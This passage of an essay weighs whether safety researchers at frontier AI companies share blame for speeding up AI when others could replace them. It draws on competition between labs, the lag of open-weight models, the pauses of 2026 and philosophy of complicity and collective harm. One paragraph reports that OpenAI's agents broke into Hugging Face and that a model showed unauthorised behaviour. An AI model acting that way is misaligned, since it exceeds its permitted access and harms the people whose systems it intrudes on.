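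But almost anyone can believe this about their own job. If the combined effect of a company's staff is very harmful, at least some of them must be doing harm, and those people may have the same good intentions as everyone else. Carlsmith advises people to judge each case separately and to allow for their own bias. For the researcher, that means judging her actual tasks, because her opinion of the company can't show whether her project is good or harmful.

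### How one competitor speeds up the others

A strong new competitor can speed up AI even if its own researchers add nothing. Rivals release products sooner to keep their customers, and investors see that a newcomer can compete, so they fund more newcomers.

In a 2023 exchange about whether a careful AI company would be good for the world, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months. The critic thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. No other company had products at the level of those two at the time, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken longer over each step. When Anthropic offered a model that could read about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, OpenAI needed something impressive in return.

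The person defending careful companies agreed that competition has this effect but thought it was much smaller. OpenAI and its rivals were already well funded and would have kept doing research at nearly full speed if ChatGPT had come out later. GPT-4 would also soon have had much the same effect, as Christiano argued too. An early release also alerts governments sooner, which partly offsets the harm for anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

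The critic's guess does look high. It credits Anthropic with a speedup of three to five months, or 13 to 22 weeks, for making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 somewhat earlier, whereas even Habryka's estimate for the whole effect of ChatGPT was only 8 to 16 weeks. The critic expected the effect to compound, but as Shah's argument about exponential growth showed, a lead measured in time need not grow.

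The defender had been more worried about careful companies in mid-2022, before ChatGPT started the race. Once several rich companies are competing, one more adds less pressure. The share of a company's effect that others would have had anyway therefore depends on when it joins, and the founders of the second or third strong developer can probably discount much less of their effect than the founders of the tenth.

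The same is true of investors. One of Anthropic's early backers has complained that critics wrongly assume AI would come much more slowly without such investments. Later money was probably easy to replace. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, bought $500 million of non-voting shares when the company was already established. It is harder to say who else would have paid for the first year.

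In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes his strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and competition leads other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He writes that this works better for a leading company, but he concedes the critics' point that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

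Such a company might still be worth having if it is safer than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave an example in which things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and only 60 per cent if another company does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But racing doesn't guarantee that Anthropic wins. If it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance that things go well is

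1/3 × 80 + 2/3 × 60 = 66.7 per cent.

Anthropic adds 6.7 percentage points by racing, provided that its presence doesn't also leave everyone less time. If each month of lost time subtracts two percentage points, as it roughly did in Gan's scenario, the benefit is gone once Anthropic has sped up the field by a little over three months. The critic's guess of three to five months would be about enough to cancel it. If a whole year subtracts only one point, as in the example of the 47 minutes, Anthropic could speed up AI by more than six years before it did more harm than good. So people who agree about how careful Anthropic is can still disagree about whether it should exist.

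The critic also predicted that a careful company would resist any rule that seriously slowed it down, because it could not attract investors and talent while calling loudly for a slowdown. The defender doubted this, since a rule that affects every company need not hurt any one of them. Amodei's November 2026 essay is evidence for the defender, because in it he asks for laws that would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, even though Anthropic was on its way to a stock market listing and had plenty of reason to keep quiet. Congress has not yet passed such a law, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to a strict one.

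### The founders' work on GPT

Critics also blame Anthropic's founders for their earlier work at OpenAI, where several of them helped build the early GPT models. One critic argues that they acted as moderate accelerationists, and that without their work scaling up these models, perhaps nobody would have developed a product like ChatGPT. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, citing Amodei's work on the early GPTs as his example.

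This counts against P1. If few other groups were willing to bet so much on larger language models in 2019 and 2020, others would not have done the same work about as soon. Christiano's view that the field underrated such spending also counts against P1.

A defender of the companies conceded that GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI without directly benefiting safety. He still thought it was better for large language models to arrive early, because a later start, with better chips, would have left an overhang and led to faster progress once companies tried. The critic replied that the race after ChatGPT had also increased investment in chips. The defender accepted this but still expected an earlier start to mean slower progress later.

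The critic's reply is hard to avoid, given how much the cloud companies now spend on data centres and AI chips. The defender's argument works only if chips would have improved at much the same rate without the boom. Some chips would have, because phones and games also need them, but nobody would have built data centres on this scale for customers who did not exist yet.

The defender also thought that Anthropic's leaders had significantly sped up the arrival of powerful AI, but that an ordinary new employee would have a very small effect. A researcher who joins in 2026 is not responsible for a decision made in 2019, but she does add to whatever the company does next.

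### How far behind the followers are

The easiest way to estimate how soon others would follow is to look at how far behind they are now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It counts the days between each model and the first time the best closed models reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

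Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months using METR's data on time horizons. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An earlier comparison of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably a better guide to what the models can do.

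The gap also depends on when it is measured. While the best open-weight model trails the closed models, its lag grows by a day each day until a new open-weight release closes much of the gap. Followers also look closer than they are when a closed developer holds back a finished model.

Raschka's figure of three months measures how far the followers are behind with the leaders' help, so the delay would probably have been longer if all the leading developers had stopped. The followers can see which of the leaders' products work, read whatever the leaders publish and hire people who have worked for them. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without the leaders, the followers would have had to work out more for themselves.

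Some effects go in the opposite direction. Without the leaders, the followers could hire more good researchers, buy more chips and win more customers. Let T be the time the leaders need to reach some dangerous capability, L the followers' lag, and s the followers' speed without the leaders, relative to the leaders' speed now. The leaders' absence delays that capability by

(T + L)/s − T.

If T is 24 months and L is three months, the delay depends on s as follows.

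| Followers' speed without the leaders | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the leaders' speed now | about half a month |
| The same speed | 3 months |
| 0.9 times | 6 months |
| Two-thirds | 16.5 months |

If they lose only a tenth of their speed, the delay doubles, just as it would if the lag doubled. Raschka measured L, but the delay depends at least as much on s.

For a single company, the relevant lag is that of its nearest rivals, not the lag behind closed models. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These rivals do much of their own research and could hire Anthropic's staff if it disappeared, so s might be close to 1 or above it. For all the leading companies together, s is probably well below 1, because the remaining developers would have nobody ahead of them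 to copy. "Others will build it" is therefore a much better argument for one of several close rivals than for the whole group.

Better evidence would come from watching what followers do when they lose access to a leader. The commenter who gave the 80 and 60 per cent figures thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation significantly harder, and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because of this. If that is right, the followers' earlier speed depended heavily on the leaders. Raschka's figure of 93 days is shorter than Epoch AI's average from earlier in the year, so it is not evidence of a growing gap, but the two figures come from different tests and one new release can change his.

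Laboratory records could also show whether a rival had started on the same method before the leader announced it. If so, someone else would probably have developed it without the leader. Companies rarely publish such records, but former employees could compare dates, as Christiano and Habryka tried to do for RLHF.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

All these estimates hold the rivals' plans fixed. In 2026 several of the plans changed.

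On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, and noted that agreement could be difficult.

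OpenAI then paused training and evaluating its most capable models without an agreement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

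On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff also moved to safety work. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

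How much a delay like this achieves depends on the other companies. Suppose two companies would reach a dangerous capability on the same day, and one of them pauses for six weeks. The world gains six weeks if the other company pauses too, and no time if it carries on. If there is a one-in-four chance that the other company pauses, the expected gain is a week and a half, which is more than 300 times the 47 minutes by which an average researcher speeds up AI.

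The events of 2026 are weak evidence that companies respond to one another. OpenAI paused because of its own accidents, while Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down without falling behind. That would be a response in a sense, since one company's pause would have made it easier for another to pause. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause.

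Still, these companies gave up time they could have used to get ahead, with no guarantee that the others would do the same. The pauses were short and don't show that any company would stop for a year, but they make it harder to claim that every rival will always go as fast as it can. Chinese developers had announced nothing similar, but if they depend on copying the leaders' ideas and outputs, a pause by the leaders could slow them down too.

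Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on the day Anthropic announced its delay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

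The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles these questions, a company can support the idea and still train its next model as fast as before. But the two men who run OpenAI now say that what their rivals build depends partly on what everyone agrees to, so they can't also treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed when they justify their own.

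Amodei's "race to the top" raises the same problem, because it works only if other companies react to what Anthropic does. If they copy its safety practices to keep up with it, they will probably also rush out new models when it releases one. A company that takes credit for spreading safety practices therefore has to accept some blame for the faster releases too.

Shared limits would also change how the safety researcher's work affects the speed of AI. If companies could pass a limit only by showing that their safeguards were good enough, extra capabilities work would help them reach the limit sooner but not pass it sooner. Better safeguards would help them pass it sooner, so her safety research could speed up AI more than an engineer's capabilities work, though the AI that arrived sooner would also be safer than it is likely to be without such a rule.

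## What follows if everyone reasons this way

Suppose all 10,000 researchers in the earlier example accept the replaceability argument. Each believes that someone else would do the same work about as soon, so each counts her own contribution to acceleration as zero. Yet together they cause all the acceleration that comes from research. P4, the premise that only the difference I make counts, seems to excuse every one of them.

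Any one researcher can be replaceable even if a large group of them is not. Suppose 2,000 able people outside the field would each take a vacant post. If one researcher refuses to work, an outsider replaces her and nothing changes. The same is true for the first 2,000 refusals, but each one after that leaves a post empty.

A group's effect can also exceed the sum of its members' separate effects when there are no outsiders. With β at 0.3, one researcher who stays out of the field for three years delays dangerous AI by 47 minutes. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives about five and a half months, but if 5,000 researchers all stayed out, the delay would be more than eight months, because each loss slows progress more when fewer researchers remain.

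So each researcher can be right that she makes little or no difference, even though the group makes a large one. Philosophers disagree about what that means for her choice.

### Redundant acts and tiny acts

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who wishes his country did no research on chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would if he didn't. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take that job too. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

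Glover separates the replaceability excuse from the claim that one person's effect is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts about doing the same again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave satisfied that none of them has harmed anyone, though the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover answers that when harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as causing its share of the noticeable harm.

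That is a good reply to a researcher who ignores her 47 minutes because they are so few, but not to one who says she is replaceable. If a 101st bandit had been waiting to eat whatever the others left, a bandit who stayed at home would not have saved the villagers any food.

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this second kind of case pre-emption. An act can have a large effect and still make no difference, because someone else would have done much the same thing. He thinks this is common in markets, though often only partial. For example, under a scheme that caps carbon emissions and lets firms trade permits, a household that cuts its emissions frees permits for others to use. Because some emissions need no permit, cutting a tonne probably still lowers the total, but by less than a tonne, so r is between 0 and 1.

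People often respond to both excuses by asking "What if everyone did that?" Following an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, Glover thinks this question achieves little. A fair description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally good scientist would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the results would be no worse. Leaving out such facts changes the answer, but acting on that answer can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms because it would be good if every country did may find that no other country has disarmed.

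Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not have done. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects sometimes reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. But Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a family to support and no prospect of another job could reasonably find these effects too weak to justify refusing. The effects matter more if an AI researcher is famous.

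### Harming people together

Parfit (1984) challenged P4 more directly in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If only the difference each person made counted, neither would have done wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act that makes nobody worse off by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a group of acts that together cause harm.

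This seems to cover the replaceable researcher, but Parfit also needs a rule for who belongs to the group. Without one, the group could include anyone, since the man would also have lived if both killers and Fred Astaire had acted differently. Parfit defines it as the smallest group for which, if every member had acted differently, nobody would have suffered the harm.

In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should save the third person. X alone could have prevented the poisoned man's death, so the group responsible for it consists only of X.

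A safety researcher for whom P1, P2 and P3 were exactly true would be in much the same position as Y, because the harm would happen without her and she would do some good that nobody else would do. The company would be in X's position, because neither she nor the runner-up could have filled the post if the company had not created it. If rivals would have done the same work, the smallest group might be the leaders of all the companies, still far fewer people than everyone willing to work for them. So Parfit's rule, which looks like an objection to the replaceability argument, could imply that the employers are to blame and the employees are not. That holds only if r is 1, because a researcher who brings dangerous AI forward by even a day makes things worse in a way that Y does not.

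Björn Petersson argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that one can accept Parfit's point about sets of acts without holding that merely taking part matters morally. Christopher Kutz, by contrast, bases responsibility on taking part.

Parfit changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. If the two killers didn't know about each other, each acted wrongly because he had every reason to think his shot would kill. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other more likely to do it. If neither is true, each should still hold his fire if there is any chance that the other will too, because holding back can't make things worse and might save a life.

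A researcher who would give up no useful safety work by refusing the job could reason that refusing is the safe choice, because it might leave the post empty and at worst changes nothing. If she would give up useful work, she has to estimate how likely others are to refuse too. Parfit notes that even a small loss of this kind changes the problem, because an act that helps only if others join in then does harm if they don't.

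### Rare acts with large effects

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends the view that an act matters only for the difference it makes. In his main example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but each has a one in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order another crate. On average, then, buying one chicken causes the suffering of one chicken. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's example of firms that create 250 jobs for every thousand newcomers works the same way.

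Kagan's answer works for threshold cases, where an individual doesn't know whether her act will be the one that counts, but much less well for redundancy. He imagines someone who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase can't trigger a new order, and Kagan sees no objection to it apart from its influence on other people. Richard Chappell goes further in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, it would be deluded to "cooperate" with them by holding back, and the fault lies with them.

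Critics have mostly attacked Kagan's averages. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, points to slack in supply chains. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of changing how many he prints, so the average is misleading. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack usually makes thresholds rarer but the effect of crossing one larger. To treat the chance as zero, a buyer would have to know a lot about where the threshold is and what others will do.

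AI companies have plenty of slack because they can leave a post open, hire a contractor or give more work to AI agents. A researcher who knows that her team's headcount is fixed for the year is in the same position as the customer who knows about the 66 chickens, but only until the year ends. Hedden similarly points out that a fall in profits may not change the size of farmers' herds this season but might change their later investments.

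Julia Nefsky raises a different objection, about effects that nobody could feel. In a case adapted from Parfit, 10,000 people each add a pint of water to a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about a drop, and she denies that one drop could make any man less thirsty. This is less of a problem for acceleration, because the 47 minutes are measurable and whether a catastrophe happens doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

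### Sharing out the acceleration

Some people would rather divide the total effect among everyone involved than count only the difference each person makes. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each participant's share is the amount they add when participants join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a company has one post and two equally able candidates, A and B. The work requires the company and either candidate. There are six possible orders of the company, A and B.

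| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes the work possible |
|---|---|
| Company, A, B | A |
| Company, B, A | B |
| A, company, B | Company |
| B, company, A | Company |
| A, B, company | Company |
| B, A, company | Company |

Under the Shapley value, the company gets 2/3 of the credit and each candidate gets 1/6. Each candidate's counterfactual impact is 0, because the other would have done the work, while the company's is the whole result. If the work brings some capability forward by ten days, each candidate's Shapley share is about 1.7 days.

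With n equally able candidates, the company's share is n/(n + 1) and each candidate's is 1/(n(n + 1)). Nine candidates would get 1/90 each, or less than three hours of the ten days. Adding candidates therefore shrinks each one's share but never reduces it to zero. If there are two interchangeable companies and only one person who can do the work, the shares reverse, so she gets 2/3 and each company gets 1/6.

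The method also works when the runner-up is slightly worse. If A would bring the capability forward by 10 days and B by 9, the company's share is 6.5 days, A's is 2 and B's is 1.5. A's counterfactual impact, ignoring anyone further down the chain, is 1 day.

The Shapley value assigns 1.5 days to B, which is odd because B never joined the company. It depends on what each participant could have contributed, so B, the rejected candidate, gets nearly as much of the blame as the person who did the work.

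Using shares to make decisions has a more serious problem. Parfit describes a rescue in which it takes four people to save 100 trapped miners. Four are already going, and I could join them or save ten other people alone. If I join, my share is a fifth of the miners, or 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners will live either way, so ten people die because I counted shares. Suppose instead that only four people can go, that I am one of them, and that I could save 50 people elsewhere. My share of the miners is only 25, so counting shares favors leaving, but if I leave, all 100 die. The Shapley value also credits me with 20 lives in the first case and 25 in the second, so using it to decide leads to the same two mistakes.

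Kagan objects for the same reason. Someone's share of what a group does doesn't show what would change if that person acted differently. In the example with two equal candidates, suppose A would use the job to run safety tests that are worth as much as half a day's delay and that B would never run. If A weighed half a day of benefit against a share of 1.7 days of harm, she would refuse the job. B would then take it, the acceleration would be the same, and nobody would run the tests.

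Shares are more useful for dividing a prize or the cost of repairing some damage, where they have to add up to the whole. Counterfactual impacts often don't add up to the whole. In the rescue that needs all four people, 100 people would have died if any one rescuer had been missing, so each rescuer has a counterfactual impact of 100 lives, and the four impacts add up to 400 although only 100 people were saved.

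### People who think alike

Both Kagan's averages and the runner-up comparison treat other people's choices as fixed. That may be a mistake if those people read the same arguments and think about them in the same way. Suppose A and B have similar training, the same values and the same evidence. If an argument persuades A to refuse the job, it will probably persuade B too.

Decision theorists disagree about whether A should take this into account. According to causal decision theory, she should count only what her choice causes, and her refusal doesn't cause B to refuse. Under rival theories, she should treat her choice as evidence of what B will do, or choose as if she were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as she does. If A and B think exactly alike, the policy is either that both are willing to take the job or that neither is. Those policies differ by the full ten days, even though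 A's counterfactual impact is zero.

In a note on his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith says that even when working at a harmful company would do good, one has to ask whether taking the job is compatible with a decision theory that accounts for correlated choices. He does not work out the answer in detail, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

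*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses the same idea against P4, arguing that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed them. They would add up, but the total would be limited. Christiano guessed that if safety researchers made up a tenth of the field and had no concern for side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent, which is less than 11 days over three years. Whether that is too much depends on what all those researchers achieve for safety, because anyone who counts the whole group's harm also has to count its benefits.

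Thinking about the group can still change the answer, because a company can replace one person much more easily than several hundred. In the earlier example, with 6 units of safety benefit, 10 of acceleration harm, r_s at 0.2 and r_c at 0.9, the job did 3.8 units of good. Suppose that 300 people like the researcher are making the same choice, and that for the group as a whole r_s is 0.1 and r_c is only 0.4. Each job then comes to

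0.9 × 6 − 0.6 × 10 = −0.6.

Taking the job is worthwhile for one person who treats the others' choices as fixed, but harmful if all 300 follow the same policy. If r_c were 0.5, the policy would still do a little good, so the result depends on how quickly the companies would run out of replacements. The elasticity formula can't show this because it describes small changes.

It also takes only one willing candidate to fill a post. If the researcher refuses and each of five runners-up independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing too, the post stays empty 59 per cent of the time. Adding a sixth who would take the job whatever the others did reduces that to zero. Ordinary engineering jobs attract many such people. Safety jobs may attract few, but if all the candidates for those jobs refused, the company would also lose its safety team.

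Carlsmith describes a similar limit for companies. He argues that Anthropic can't treat its choice as a choice for every company in the race, because some of the others say they will charge ahead whatever anyone does, so their decisions aren't correlated with Anthropic's. This is his answer to the argument that Anthropic should shut down because it would want every company in the race to do so. He allows that some decision theories might tell Anthropic to follow the policy those companies would adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

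Nobody has measured how many people's decisions are correlated with the researcher's. The group is certainly much smaller than the whole field, and sharing her worries isn't enough to belong to it. Rogero and Carlsmith both fear that AI will destroy humanity, but Rogero advises engineers to stay away from frontier developers and Carlsmith joined one. If the group has 300 average members, three years of their combined work would speed up AI by about ten days, before any discount for replacement. That is well worth counting, but it is far less than the speedup from the 10,000.

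### When staff refuse together

Parfit argues that someone who has done the best she can alone may still have acted wrongly if she could have persuaded a group to do something better. For staff at AI companies, the better option could be to refuse certain work together.

The most successful threat of this kind helped OpenAI carry on as before. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. They risked little, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and they could have continued the same research there. The episode shows that a nearly unanimous staff can overrule a board, but not that staff would make a similar threat to slow the company down.

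The safety researchers who left OpenAI in spring 2024 had much less effect on the company, which went on releasing models. One departure did change how it treated former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign the agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the news site *Vox* reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI released most former employees from them. Many other people could have done Kokotajlo's job, but few were willing to give up that much money to speak freely.

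Petitions have a mixed record. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other contractors continued the work, so the protest affected Google more than the Pentagon. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. *Time* reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

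The rebellion that Curi reported may have made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down in 2026, but neither company gave staff pressure as its reason, and there is no good way to tell how much the rebellion mattered.

These cases suggest that the effect of a refusal depends less on how many people refuse than on whether the company could manage without them. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 researchers accounted for half of all progress. If those 100 stopped work for six weeks and nobody could take over from them, the field would lose about three weeks of progress, more than 600 times what an average researcher adds in three years. They would also give up more than most, since many own valuable shares. A stoppage at one company would mainly help its rivals.

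Parfit discusses a partial solution to this problem, in which each person promises to act only if all the others promise too, so nobody has to make a pointless sacrifice. He warns that large groups rarely reach unanimity, so a pledge among researchers would work better if it took effect at some lower number, such as 60 of the 100, with enough of them at each leading company. A researcher who signed could keep her job and continue her safety work until enough others had signed.

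## Complicity and integrity

In 2015, when 80,000 Hours withdrew its early defence of harmful jobs, it gave an example that challenges P4, the premise that only the difference I make counts. A hitman is about to shoot someone, and you shoot the victim a moment before he would. The victim dies at almost the same time either way, but most moral theories that look beyond consequences imply that you did something wrong.

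Taking part in a harm is not always excusable just because it would have happened anyway. Even MacAskill, who defends taking some harmful jobs, does not defend working as a hitman or a concentration camp guard, which he calls "reprehensible".

In the hitman case, the person who fires early means to kill and does it alone, whereas an AI researcher at a frontier developer does not want a catastrophe and can contribute to one only through what her company does. In philosophy, "complicity" means responsibility for a wrong that others carry out.

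A safety researcher can be complicit only if her company is doing something wrong. The most likely candidate is that it exposes eight billion people to a risk of death without asking them. That could be wrong even if no catastrophe follows, just as drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Anyone who thinks the company is justified in taking this risk will not think she is complicit in it. For everyone else, the question is whether she is still complicit if someone else would have taken her place.

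### Taking part in a joint project

In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) examines harms that no single person could have prevented. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which hundreds of planes started a firestorm. Adding or removing one crew would hardly have changed the outcome. If people were responsible only for the difference they individually made, nobody in the planes would be responsible for the firestorm.

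Kutz holds that people are accountable for what they do together if they take part intentionally, each doing their own part to achieve something as a group. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* illustrates this with Kutz's example of a picnic. One person buys the wine and another buys the cheese, both because they are having a picnic. Each can say "we had a picnic", although each caused only part of it. In the same sense, every member of the bomber crews can say that together they burned Dresden.

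Being replaceable is no defence on this view, because a replaceable crew member takes part as fully as anyone else. How others should respond to him is a separate question, which Kutz thinks depends on his position and his relationship to the victims.

Kutz blames people only for collective harms they intentionally take part in, so they can try to escape blame by describing their work narrowly. He imagines a pacifist, Miriam, who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, removes this excuse by blaming people for any collective harm they knowingly take part in, even if their contribution has no effect.

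Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people have no trouble deceiving themselves about their work. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but can't reject the rules of the game. Her main example, an extreme one, is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in concentration camps. Whatever he thought of himself, he could not coherently claim to be an innocent upholder of the law while serving the SS.

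### Contributing to what others do

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that complicity requires a causal contribution. An accomplice makes a difference to the world by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. But the contribution doesn't have to be necessary. Someone who lends tools to a burglar has helped if the burglar uses them, even if he could have got in without them. If the tools had no effect on the burglary, the lender has only tried to help.

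Gardner applies this to an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer may be right that just as many weapons would be sold without him. But Gardner denies that the sales the dealer takes from his competitors cancel out the sales he makes, because he has to justify his own sales, not theirs. Preventing their sales could justify his only if he sold weapons for that purpose, and he obviously doesn't.

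This directly challenges P4. A researcher who discounts her acceleration subtracts what the runner-up for her job would have done. But safety researchers join frontier developers to do safety work, and hardly any join to stop a runner-up from speeding up AI. She could try to justify her acceleration by the good she hopes to do, but she would have to justify the full amount, not the discounted one.

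In the earlier illustrative figures, one researcher's safety work saved 24,000 expected lives and her acceleration caused 7,200 expected deaths. Suppose r is 0.8 for both. Under P4 she saves 4,800 lives and causes 1,440 deaths, so she should take the job. If she may not discount the harm, she must still discount the good, because a benefit that would have happened anyway can't justify a harm. She would then save 4,800 lives and cause 7,200 deaths, so she should refuse.

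That conclusion is hard to accept, because the people at risk would be safer if she took the job. Gardner's requirement suits the arms dealer, who has thought of an excuse for something he does for money, but it suits a researcher less well if she worked out the effects of replacement before she decided. In places Gardner asks only that people took into account the facts they later rely on, and a researcher who has honestly estimated r meets this weaker requirement.

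Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies to Gardner with a New Zealand case. A man called Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store. He went to keep watch outside without telling them, and never gave a warning. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over. Kutz argues that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice even without changing what the burglars did, because help of that kind could have made a difference. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* defends the causal requirement against Kutz by arguing that it can handle cases in which a harm has more causes than it needs.

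This dispute matters less for people at AI companies than one might expect. If the company uses a researcher's method, she has contributed causally, even if the runner-up would have found the same method, and neither Kutz nor Gardner would excuse her merely because she was replaceable. They would disagree about a researcher whose method the company never used. Kutz could still call her complicit, while Gardner would call her work a failed attempt to contribute.

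### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. How much blame a person deserves depends on four things:

- how bad the wrong is;
- whether the person is responsible for contributing, which requires that they acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong;
- how much they contributed or might have contributed;
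- how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

Sharing the purpose makes things worse, but Lepora and Goodin don't require it. Contributing knowingly is enough.

The size of a contribution to a wrong depends partly on its centrality, which is the sum of the probabilities of the ways the wrong could happen that would require the contribution. Suppose a company could reach a dangerous capability by three routes, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and an engineer's work is necessary only on the last. The centrality of the engineer's work is then 0.2.

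Lepora and Goodin assess whether a contribution could make a difference based on what was known beforehand. If four members of a firing squad all hit the victim's heart, no single shot made a difference to whether the victim died. But each shot could have been necessary, because the other three guns might have jammed.

Centrality works much like 1 − r, so this account comes closer to P4 than Kutz's or Gardner's does. A replaceable person contributes less and deserves less blame, but she is blameless only if her work would have made no difference in any realistic scenario.

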